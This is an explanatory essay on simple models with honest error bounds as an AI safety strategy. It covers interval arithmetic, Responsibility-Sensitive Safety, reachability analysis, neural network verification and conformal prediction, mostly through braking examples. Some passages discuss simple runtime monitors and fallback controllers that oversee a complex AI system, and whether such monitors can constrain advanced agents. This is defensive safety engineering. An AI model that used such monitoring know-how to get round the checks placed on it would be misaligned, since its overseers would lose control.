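# Simple models with honest error bounds as a safety strategy for AI

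## What a simple model with an error bound is, and what it is for

In engineering, a model is a description of a system that people use to predict what the system will do from measurements. Engineers deliberately keep some models simple enough to analyse everything the model does. Other models are opaque. Large neural networks are the main example today, because anyone can observe their outputs but nobody can fully check their reasoning. Opaque models are often far more accurate, but a simple model comes with an error bound, which is a stated range around each prediction that should contain the truth, and an argument for that range that other people can check. One strategy for making AI systems safe is to rely on simple models with error bounds where a mistake would do serious harm, even if that makes predictions less accurate.

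A car's stopping distance can be predicted by a simple model with an error bound. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). Suppose we know from the speedometer that the speed is between 19 and 21 m/s, roughly 70 km/h, and from the state of the road that the deceleration is between 5 and 8 m/s². The shortest stopping distance combines the lowest speed with the hardest braking, 19²/(2 × 8) = 22.6 m. The longest combines the highest speed with the weakest braking, 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 m. All other combinations fall in between. Calculating with ranges instead of single numbers in this way is called interval arithmetic. A system that brakes 44.1 m before an obstacle will stop in time if the two ranges are right.

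The formula ignores slopes, tyre wear and much else, but most of these omissions don't invalidate the bound. Even if the deceleration varies, the distance stays within the same limits as long as the deceleration remains between 5 and 8 m/s² throughout the stop. Most of the uncertainty in the distance comes from the deceleration. With a perfect speedometer reading of 20 m/s, the range would still be 25 to 40 m, so an engineer who wants a tighter bound should measure the road rather than improve the speedometer.

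A neural network trained on millions of recorded stops could replace the formula and would usually be within 1 m of the true distance. On a good dry road it predicts 27 m, so the car brakes at 28 m, which is 16 m later than with the crude system. On a patch of spilt diesel, the network may be wrong by 2 m or by 15 m. We can't use its record on ordinary roads to limit that error or to estimate reliably how often it occurs.

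Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If the network fails badly in one stop out of a thousand, there is about a 37 percent chance that a thousand test stops will reveal no failure. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove a general form of this point in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They calculate that a company would have to cover about thirty billion miles to show by driving alone that a car causes a fatality no more than once in a billion hours, and that a change to one line of the planning software would restart the count. The argument applies only to rare failures, since an afternoon of testing will reveal an error that occurs once in twenty stops.

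Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected harm when we know the probabilities of the outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. Training a network to be accurate lowers its average error on data like its training data, which reduces only risk. Varshney counts interpretable models as inherently safe design, like keeping hydrogen out of an airship, and accepts that they may be somewhat less accurate on ordinary data.

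### Three kinds of claim

"This car needs between 22.6 and 44.1 m to stop" can mean three different things, and it matters which one a designer relies on.

It may be a worst-case bound, which holds for every case that its assumptions allow. No probability enters, and one counterexample inside the assumptions refutes it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, built a safety rule of this kind on the same v²/(2a). Their rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives the smallest gap that a car must keep from the car in front:

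d = v₁t + ½ct² + (v₁ + ct)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and the front car, and t is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it may still accelerate at up to c, and afterwards it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. With both cars at 20 m/s, t = 0.5 s, c = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 29 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rule, proves that the formula gives the smallest safe gap under these assumptions, since a collision can happen from any shorter one.

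The only doubt left is whether the assumptions hold. A "worst case" is the worst of the cases that someone decided to take seriously. For example, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rule, expressly excludes the possibility that a comet hits the front car and stops it instantly.

The sentence may instead report coverage, the share of cases in which the stated range contains the true value. Coverage of 95 percent allows the range to miss in the other 5 percent of cases, and doesn't specify which cases those are. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges can be right for 95 percent of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough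 for older patients. Similarly, a braking system's ranges could have 95 percent coverage and be wrong for every stop on a wet road, if wet roads account for no more than one stop in twenty.

Without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee 95 percent coverage in each particular situation. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that the ranges would need infinite average length. They also prove that if the guarantee is relaxed to 95 percent within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, no method does essentially better than giving everyone a 99.5 percent range.

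People often want a probability for the single case: this stop, on this road, has a 2 percent chance of taking more than 40 m. The car makes this stop only once, so no frequency can directly confirm or refute the figure. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, surveys what such statements might mean and finds the concept "highly problematic", though still useful in practice. On the most promising reading, the number depends on the information the forecaster has. If the forecaster learns that the road is wet, the 2 percent may become 10, and if they then learn that the tyres are new, it may fall to 4, without an error at any step. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, describes the same problem in medicine, where valid methods that use different risk factors assign very different risks to the same patient. This can happen because every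 patient belongs to many groups, each with its own rate.

Outsiders can at least check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate it with a program that looks for disease in retinal scans. If the program is well calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80 percent chance of disease do show disease. Calibration is again a property of groups, so a program that gave every patient the clinic's average rate of disease would be well calibrated but useless for telling which patients have it.

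Measurements of coverage and calibration also apply only to the conditions under which they were made. Engineers call a difference between those conditions and the conditions of use distribution shift. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that then meets snow in Boston. The shift can be much less visible. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines sets of answers that should include the correct one 70 percent of the time. Coverage stayed within two percentage points of that target when a model ran with the settings used for calibration. With other settings, it fell short by 15 to 22 points on average, depending on the model.

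Worst-case bounds can also fail. On ice, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², the car in the example may need 110 m to stop, so the figure of 44.1 m is false. But the designer wrote down the assumption that failed, a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², so an engineer can look for violations of it, perhaps using a thermometer to warn of ice.

### Honest ranges and useful ranges

A range is honest if it contains the truth as often as its author claims. An honest range can still be too wide to be useful. "Between 0 and 1,000 m" is true of every stop the car will make, but a car that braked a kilometre ahead of each obstacle would be useless in a city. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues face the same problem in choosing B, the hardest braking they allow for in the front car. A larger B makes the rule true in more situations. If B is infinite, the required gap in the example above grows from 29 to 54 m, and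 the rule treats every car ahead as if it stood still, which they say "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". The degree to which a bound treats safe situations as unsafe is usually called its conservatism.

Making the range too narrow is more tempting than making it too wide. A range of 30 to 32 m would let the car drive faster and would seem to come from a better instrument, but it is dishonest if the true distances run from 23 to 44 m.

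*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numerical forecasting by language models, starts from an interval score that penalises both faults. The score is the width of the range plus, when the truth lies outside it, the size of the miss times 2/α, where α is the permitted rate of misses. Lower scores are better. For a 90 percent range, each metre of miss adds 20. The range from 22.6 to 44.1 m scores 21.5 every time. The range from 30 to 32 m scores 2 when it is right and 82 when the car needs 36 m. If misses of that size happen in one stop out of five, the narrow range still has the better average. That is tolerable in a forecasting contest, but it makes the score a poor guide for a car that would hit something every fifth time.

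When people ask language models for ranges, the ranges are mostly too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for ranges that would contain the true answer 90 percent of the time, and the best model managed 79.1 percent. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) had AI agents estimate causal effects from synthetic data, for which the true answer is known. The agents' 95 percent ranges contained it 39 percent of the time. In 72 percent of the misses, the central estimate was good but the range was too short; the typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide. Requesting a higher confidence level does not necessarily help. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small models that are now old. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, gave ranges that contained 63 percent of the answers when they requested 90 percent and 64 percent when they requested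 99. Conformal prediction, which resizes ranges according to the errors on held-out cases, brought coverage close to the requested level.

Some models do give well-calibrated ranges on some tasks. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked six models for 80 percent ranges on the results of economics studies that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. For five of them, including GPT-6 Astra, coverage was between 74.7 and 82.9 percent, close to the 80 percent target. But in the tests by Leban and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's 95 percent ranges contained the true value only 46 percent of the time. A good record on one task is therefore weak evidence about the next, even for the same model. A wide range is not a sign of honesty either. In one set of experimental forecasts that *Predictive Credit* (2026) analyses, the ranges for accuracy roughly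 doubled in width, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2 to 61.3 percent.

### Three jobs for a crude model

The crude braking formula alone can determine when the car brakes. The car then brakes at 44.1 m every time, so it slows its passengers earlier than necessary at the many stops that would have taken 25 m.

The formula can also work as a runtime monitor, which watches another system as it operates. The neural network drives the car, and the formula only checks whether the gap still exceeds 44.1 m and raises an alarm when it does not. Because the formula is crude, some of these alarms will be false, but only when the network lets the gap shrink to the threshold. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2.1 m between checks, so the threshold has to increase by that much.

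The crude model can also serve as a fallback controller, a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the main one looks unsafe. Here it would apply the brakes. RSS combines this job with monitoring. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes each rule of this type as a condition to keep true and a "proper response" for when that condition is about to fail, in this case braking. A monitor needs only a threshold for raising an alarm, but a fallback controller also needs an action that leads to safety from every state in which the alarm might go off.

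### Four positions and what divides them

One approach is to act directly on the simple model, with a proof that its error stays within the bound. Another is to keep the accurate but opaque model and give its predictions ranges calibrated on its past errors. Many control engineers prefer the Simplex architecture, in which a simple system monitors a complex one and can take over from it. Sceptics doubt that anything simple enough to analyse can constrain an advanced AI system.

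The first disagreement is about accuracy: whether the 16 m that the crude car loses affects only comfort, or whether in other settings a rough prediction can itself kill people. The second is about honesty when conditions change, since a proof with a false assumption and a coverage rate from last year's data can both mislead. The third is about what a simple monitor can measure. A sensor can measure the gap to the car in front, but it is far from obvious what the equivalent number is when an AI agent writes software or negotiates a contract. The fourth is about the fallback. A car can nearly always brake, but an aircraft in mid-air cannot just stop, and an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more harm by stopping than by carrying on.

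## Acting on a simple model whose error is proven

The argument for letting a crude model make decisions is that engineers can find its mistakes before anyone uses it. A model that fits on a page is simple enough for them to work out what it implies in every situation its assumptions allow, including those no test driver has met. If the resulting bound on its error is too wide, they learn this from the calculation and can buy a better sensor or lower the speed. If the error later exceeds the bound, at least one assumption was false, and there are few to check. How widely this argument applies depends on how much of the real world the calculation can include before the bounds become too wide to use.

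### Calculating with ranges

The American mathematician Ramon Moore made interval arithmetic into a general method in his book *Interval Analysis* (1966). It replaces each operation on numbers with an operation on ranges:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Dividing by [c, d] means multiplying by [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain zero. The computer rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so that rounding errors stay inside the range. Each result contains every value that the operation can produce. The same holds for any chain of operations, so a single run of a program with a million steps yields a guaranteed range.

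The range is guaranteed to contain every value that can occur, but it may also contain values that can't. Take x − x, where x lies in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two x's as unrelated. Engineers call this the dependency problem. The braking formula doesn't have this problem because speed and deceleration each appear only once.

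Rewriting a formula sometimes gives tighter bounds. For x in [0, 1], the rules of interval arithmetic put x(1 − x) in [0, 1], although it never exceeds 1/4. The equivalent formula 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² contains x only once and gives the exact range, [0, 1/4]. When nobody can find such a formula, splitting the input range into pieces also tightens the bounds. With ten pieces, the upper limit for x(1 − x) falls to 0.30, and with a hundred it falls to 0.255. But a model with ten inputs, each split into ten pieces, needs ten billion calculations.

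A different defect, the wrapping effect, appears when a model predicts many steps ahead. Suppose a vehicle's position lies in a square with sides of 1 m, and each step turns this square by 45 degrees. Interval arithmetic can store only boxes aligned with the axes, so after each step the tilted box has to be enclosed in a new one. The first new box is as wide as the square's diagonal, √2 m (about 1.41 m), and the next is 2 m wide. After ten steps the box is 32 m wide, and after twenty over a kilometre, although the true square has not grown.

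### Shapes that turn with the system

Both defects arise because a box does not record how the quantities inside it are related. Other shapes, such as zonotopes, do record this. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of arrows, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. The computer can rotate a zonotope without introducing error by rotating its centre and arrows, so the square in the example keeps its 1 m sides after any number of steps.

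The unknown numbers also give the right answer for x − x. When x is written as 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1, the two copies cancel to exactly 0. Curved functions need one more step. The square is x² = 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e², and because e² lies between 0 and 1, the computer can replace the last term with 0.125 + 0.125f, where f is a new unknown between −1 and 1. Then x − x² is 0.125 − 0.125f, which gives the exact range [0, 0.25] without rewriting the expression. Most results aren't exact, however, and every curved operation adds another unknown. In long calculations the computer has to merge some unknowns, which brings back part of the overestimate.

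Reachability analysis uses such shapes to follow a system through time. The engineer starts with the set of all possible starting states, moves the set forward one short step of the model, adds the largest disturbance the assumptions allow, and repeats. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region, then no permitted start or disturbance can lead there. If one does, the danger may be real or may come from the overestimate, and the engineer has to repeat the calculation with finer steps or tighter shapes to find out which.

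### Planning with a simple model

A robot can also plan with a model much simpler than itself, if its designers know how far the robot can stray from the plan. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this, called *FaSTrack*. They describe a drone by ten numbers, which is too many to plan quickly around obstacles the drone has only just seen. Their planner therefore treats the drone as a moving point, and a calculation done in advance gives an upper limit on the distance between the point and the drone.

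A warehouse robot that moves along one line illustrates the steps. The planner treats the robot as a point that can travel at up to 1 m/s and reverse instantly. The actual robot can speed up or brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it can't follow a sudden reversal exactly.

The designers first find the largest possible gap. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the mathematics, describes this step as a differential game, a contest between two players acting continuously. One player steers the robot and tries to keep the gap small. The opponent controls the point and any outside disturbances, and tries to make the gap large. In the warehouse, the opponent does best by reversing the point while the robot is moving at full speed. The robot then moves at 2 m/s relative to the point and needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m to match the point's new velocity. The robot's best response is to trail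 the point by 0.5 m whenever it travels at full speed. If the point reverses, the robot passes it and ends up 0.5 m away on the other side, trailing again, so the gap never exceeds 0.5 m on any route.

Next, the designers enlarge every obstacle on the planner's map by 0.5 m plus the size of the robot. The planner can then use any fast method to find a route for the point around the enlarged obstacles, and a robot that follows this route will miss the real ones.

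The enlarged map closes some routes that the robot could drive through, such as a gap between shelves that leaves it 0.9 m of spare room. For a top planning speed s and an acceleration a, the bound is s²/a, so planning at 0.5 m/s cuts it to 0.125 m and reopens the gap. If a slippery floor might reduce the acceleration to 1.5 m/s², the bound at full speed rises to 0.67 m. The designers can calculate all of this from the formula before they build anything.

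The bound holds for every route, so the calculation has to run only once, and the planner can switch routes while the robot moves. But the calculation can take a lot of computation. Solving the game on a grid with 50 points for each quantity means computing 125,000 values for three quantities and about 10¹⁷ for ten. Engineers therefore look for systems that split into parts they can analyse separately.

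A later and longer paper, *FaSTrack* (2021), applies the method to a car and two drones, all in simulation. It does not establish when a finite bound exists. In the warehouse there is none if the robot can drive at only 0.8 m/s, because the point can keep getting farther away from it. The paper also leaves sensor errors to future work. The bound compares the simple model with a more detailed model, so it holds for the physical drone only if the detailed model and the allowed disturbances cover everything the drone does, which they might not if a propeller is chipped.

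Tube-based predictive control similarly plans with a model that has no disturbances, then adds a correction that pulls the real system back towards the plan. If the correction halves the gap between the system and the plan at every step, and disturbances add at most 0.1 per step, a gap that starts below 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 stays below it. The "tube" is the region within 0.2 of the planned path, and the planner keeps the whole tube inside the safety limits.

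### An optimal controller with no margin for error

A simple model offers little protection if its designer treats it as exact. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, developed in the 1960s, starts from a linear model with random noise and finds the controller with the lowest average penalty for deviations and control effort. The controller uses a filter to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements, then chooses an action based on the estimate. If it can measure the state directly instead, it remains stable even when its actuator, such as a motor, is twice as strong as the model assumes or only a little more than half as strong. Many engineers hoped that the full LQG design would tolerate similar errors, but in 1978 John Doyle showed that it has no guaranteed margin for them.

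Doyle gave a counterexample with only two state variables. Let f be the gain of the controller (how strongly it reacts to the estimated state) and d the gain of the filter (how strongly it reacts to new measurements). The optimal system becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than modelled by a fraction greater than 1/(df). Both gains grow as the designer penalises errors more heavily and assumes larger disturbances. If both equal 10, a motor that is 2 percent stronger than its data sheet states makes the system unstable.

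In robust control, which developed largely in response to such failures, the designer states how wrong the model may be at each frequency, and the controller has to stabilise every system within those limits. For a loop with one input and one output, a simple test multiplies the permitted relative error at each frequency by the loop's amplification, meaning the size of its response to a command of size 1. If the product stays below 1 at all frequencies, every permitted system is stable. A loop with a peak amplification of 2 can thus tolerate any error below 50 percent. In Doyle's example with gains of 10, the amplification reaches at least 100, so the test would have exposed the problem on paper. Permitting larger errors usually forces the designer to accept slower control.

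This history only partly supports the first position. The LQG model was very simple, and it still produced dangerous controllers because it had no error bound. But its simplicity also allowed Doyle to prove the flaw in a few lines.

### Proofs about neural networks

If engineers could prove bounds for neural networks too, they would have less reason to give up accuracy for a model they can analyse. The most basic technique for proving such bounds, interval bound propagation, applies interval arithmetic to a network layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

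For example, a layer might have two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The inputs to ReLU lie in [0.5, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.5], and ReLU doesn't change them because they are positive. If the network's output is h₁ − h₂, interval arithmetic puts it in [0, 0.8]. But x₁ cancels, so the output is 2x₂, which lies in [0.2, 0.6]. The dependency problem has doubled the width of the range in a single layer, and real networks have many layers.

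Suppose an engineer has to prove that this output never exceeds 0.7. The range [0, 0.8] is too wide to prove it. If the engineer splits the range of x₁ in half and repeats the calculation, each half gives [0.1, 0.7], which completes the proof. The best current tools combine splitting with bounds that track how each unit depends on the inputs, so that terms like x₁ can cancel. But each ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative can double the number of cases, which limits how far splitting can go.

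Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far these tools have come. Thirteen tools tried to prove or refute stated properties of networks within a time limit. Most of the properties require that a network's answer stay the same, or stay within limits, when its inputs vary within given ranges. These are some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

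| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Synthetic networks with two inputs | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small-image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
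| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the questions about the tiny transformers open. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain part of the difference. Some of the VGGNet16 questions let only a single pixel vary. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and the developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the transformer test, had already removed the easy questions. α,β-CROWN made no progress on the transformers between 2025, when it proved 125 of the 200 properties, and 2026, when it proved 123.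 Leading language models are thousands of times larger than VGGNet16.

The refuted properties are also useful, because they reveal failures that an average accuracy would not. The traffic sign networks recognise up to 96 percent of German signs correctly, but in 36 of 45 cases the tool found a small change to the image that broke the required property.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 returned at least one wrong verdict or invalid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which returned one. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but these are open to doubt because ACT gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere. The test is also bad at exposing false proofs, since its proposers had removed the cases in which a standard attack finds a counterexample. In 2025, the tool NNV similarly reported 190 proofs on a set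 of 200 image tests, and 19 of them were wrong under one of the two scoring rules. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, made no such errors, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output its full proof so that a separate program can check it.

Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list some of the best image classifiers trained this way. One of them correctly classifies 83.5 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs on which ordinary networks exceed 95 percent. For 66 percent of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. A comparable network for changes of up to 8 levels classifies 57.2 percent of the images correctly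 and has proofs for 35.5 percent. Across six such networks, 5 percent of the proof attempts were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

All these results concern a single pass through a network. When a network steers a vehicle, its output also affects its next input, so overestimates can build up from step to step, as they did with the rotating square. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al.) reports on a sister competition for this harder case.

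### Measuring the distance from a trusted model

For models between a one-line formula and a neural network in complexity, there is another way to use a simple model. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose comparing a new model with a reference that experts already trust, such as a credit score or a rule that has been in use for years. They look for the maximum deviation, the largest difference between the two models' outputs over all conceivable inputs, however unlikely. For example, a body temperature of 27 °C counts, although hardly any patient has one.

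The calculation is exact for decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives every case in a leaf the same output. Suppose the reference gives mortgage applicants a 20 percent chance of approval if their debts are high and 70 percent otherwise. A new tree gives 80 percent to those who asked for preapproval and 50 percent to the rest. The leaves overlap in four ways, and subtracting the outputs for each overlap gives differences of 60, 30, 10 and 20 points. The models therefore never differ by more than 60 points, and they differ most for applicants with high debts who asked for preapproval.

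Additive models, which compute a separate score for each input and add up the scores, are just as convenient. If the inputs can vary independently, the largest possible total is the sum of each input's largest score. Finding it takes 2,000 evaluations for 20 inputs with 100 possible values each, whereas trying every combination would take 10⁴⁰. The independence assumption can make the result too cautious because it allows impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

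For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues can only compute upper and lower bounds on the deviation, though these can be informative. They offer no specialised method for neural networks. A search can find large deviations in a network, but without further assumptions it can't rule out larger ones.

One test compared an additive model with a decision tree on American mortgage data. The additive model's predictions were furthest above the tree's where debt payments exceeded 52 percent of income, because the additive model gave a lot of weight to a request for preapproval. An expert might well side with the tree here. The additive model's predictions were furthest below the tree's in a mixed group to which the tree gave a uniform 65 percent chance. The additive model gave lower chances to those with low incomes and large loans, and an expert might prefer it here. A large difference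 between the models therefore shows where to look but not which model is wrong.

A small deviation from the reference is more informative if the reference has its own error bound. If the reference is always within 5 units of the truth and the new model is always within 3 units of the reference, then the new model is always within 8 units of the truth. A crude model can therefore be used to guarantee a bound on the error of a more accurate one. Without a bound on the reference, the deviation may be small only because both models are wrong in the same way.

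### Where the ranges come from

Every proof in this section assumes that the inputs and disturbances stay within specified ranges, and shows that the result then stays within a known range. The proofs cannot establish that this assumption holds.

The gap is widest where the ranges stand for something hard to measure. One test in VNN-COMP uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise medical questions that a chatbot should handle with care. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew a box around the resulting points, and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases and proved 418 of them. But a patient may word the question differently from all the generated paraphrases, and the proof does not apply if the new point lies outside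 the box.

Many of the tools even assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another.

Ranges for physical quantities usually come from measurements. Suppose an engineer sets the lowest deceleration at 5 m/s² because none of 2,000 measured stops fell below it. If those stops are representative, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that weaker braking occurs in fewer than about 0.15 percent of stops, but can't conclude that it never occurs. The worst-case bound on the stopping distance therefore depends on a statistical estimate, and the engineer can either widen the range to be safer or state the remaining failure rate.

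## Keeping the accurate model and measuring its error

If the ranges behind a proof come from measurements anyway, an engineer could skip the proof and measure the error of the final prediction instead. The engineer runs the neural network on recorded stops that were not used in its training, measures how far off each prediction was, and uses those errors to set a margin around future predictions. This works even if nobody understands the network. The same procedure works for the crude braking formula, but gives wider ranges because the formula's errors are larger. On this view, choosing the less accurate model does not make the error bounds more honest.

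The best-known method of this kind is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove that its ranges reach the requested coverage on average, however poor the model and however few the test cases. The proof assumes only that the data are exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old cases and the new one would not change their joint probability.

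### The procedure and a worked example

The simplest and most common version is split conformal prediction:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep n other cases as a calibration set.
2. For each calibration case, compute the error, the absolute difference between the prediction and the truth.
3. Choose α, the permitted share of misses, and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
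4. Sort the errors and call the k-th smallest q.
5. For each new case, give the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

Suppose the calibration set consists of 19 stops and α is 0.1. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest error. For a speed of 20 m/s and a typical deceleration of 6.5 m/s², the crude formula predicts a stopping distance of 30.8 m. If its two largest errors in the 19 stops were 7.8 and 9.0 m, then q is 7.8 m and the range is 23.0 to 38.6 m. The network predicts 27 m. If its two largest errors were 1.3 and 11 m, then its q is 1.3 m and its range is 25.7 to 28.3 m. Both procedures have 90 percent coverage, but the network's range is a sixth as wide. A car that starts braking when its distance from an obstacle equals the upper end of the range can therefore start 10 m later with the network.

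### Why the ranking guarantees coverage

The proof uses only the order of the errors. Once the new stop has happened, the engineer can add its error to the 19 old ones. If the stops are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The range misses the truth exactly when the new error is larger than the 18th smallest of the old errors, so that it ranks 19th or 20th. This happens with probability 2/20, or 10 percent.

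For any n and α, the new error ranks k-th or lower with probability k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

The guarantee depends on keeping the calibration cases separate from the training data. A network's errors on its training data are usually smaller than its errors on new cases, because it has been fitted to that data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates also point out that the guarantee no longer holds if an engineer compares two networks on the calibration set and keeps the better one. That network may have been chosen partly because it happened to do well on those cases, so the engineer needs fresh cases to calibrate it. Exchangeability also fails if conditions change after calibration,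 for example when winter comes.

The basic procedure gives every stop the same margin, whether the road is dry or covered in diesel. Engineers can adapt the range to the conditions by measuring errors differently. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes a popular variant in which the model itself outputs a lower and an upper estimate. The score of a calibration case is the distance from the truth to the nearer estimate, counted as negative if the truth lies between them. Suppose a network gives 26 to 28 m for a dry road and 30 to 45 m for a wet one, and the k-th smallest score is 0.4 m. Extending each range by 0.4 m at both ends gives 25.6 to 28.4 m and 29.6 to 45.4 m. If the network's own ranges are too wide, the k-th smallest score is negative and the ranges are narrowed instead.

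Any score gives the same average coverage, but a bad one makes the ranges too wide to be useful, so Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the choice of score "the single most important decision" in practice.

### Two averages in one guarantee

The 90 percent in the example is an average over calibration sets as well as over future stops. The engineer has only one calibration set, and its 19 stops may have been easy ones by chance. If the stops are independent draws from the same distribution, the coverage the engineer actually gets follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 19 stops and α = 0.1, the ranges have about a one in twelve chance of containing fewer than 80 percent of future distances. With 999 stops, the coverage will usually lie between 88 and 92 percent. An engineer who wants more certainty can calibrate for a slightly higher coverage than required.

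More data doesn't remove the other average, which is over future stops. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a short proof that no method can usefully guarantee coverage in each exact situation without assumptions about the data.

Suppose that a method did guarantee 95 percent coverage in every exact situation, whatever the world is like. Consider an absurd stopping distance, say 500 m, and one situation, described by speed, temperature, tyre wear and so on, so precisely that it practically never occurs twice. Now imagine a second world that is identical to ours except that one stop in a billion happens in exactly this situation and takes 500 m. In that world, the situation always leads to a stopping distance of 500 m, so the method's range for it must include 500 m with at least 95 percent probability.

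But the method has to work from recorded data. If there are 1,000 recorded stops, the chance that they include any of the odd stops is at most one in a million, so the data from the two worlds are almost always indistinguishable. The method must therefore include 500 m in our own world too, with a probability of at least 95 percent minus one in a million. Making the odd stops even rarer removes the remaining difference, and the same argument works for 5,000 m or any other distance, so the average range is infinitely long. The method can do no better than flipping a biased coin to report "any distance" 95 percent of the time and an empty range otherwise.

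The argument works because it allows the stopping distance to jump suddenly at a single point. An engineer can rule this out by assuming that similar situations have similar outcomes, but calibration data alone can't establish that assumption.

Barber and colleagues found that 95 percent coverage in every large group essentially requires ranges with 99.5 percent coverage overall. Such ranges are enough because they miss in only 0.5 percent of all cases. Even if every miss falls in a group that makes up 10 percent of cases, the ranges miss in 5 percent of that group.

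An engineer can guarantee coverage within groups that are named in advance, for example by sorting the calibration stops into dry, wet and icy roads and computing a separate q for each. Barber and colleagues also study larger families of groups, such as all patients who resemble a given patient, and show that the necessary width depends on how complex the family is. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists further compromises, including one that approximates coverage for individual cases by assuming that the errors come from a mixture of distributions.

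### Why rare failures need so much data

The procedure needs a k-th smallest error, so k can't be larger than n. This gives a minimum size for the calibration set:

n ≥ 1/α − 1

A 90 percent range needs at least 9 cases, a 99 percent range needs 99, and a range that may miss once in a million needs 999,999. With fewer cases, the method can only give an infinite range. The minimum applies to each group separately, so an engineer who wants the one-in-a-million rate on dry, wet and icy roads needs almost three million stops, a third of them on ice. Wilks's formula, which nuclear engineers use to decide how many times to run a simulation, comes from a similar argument about ranks.

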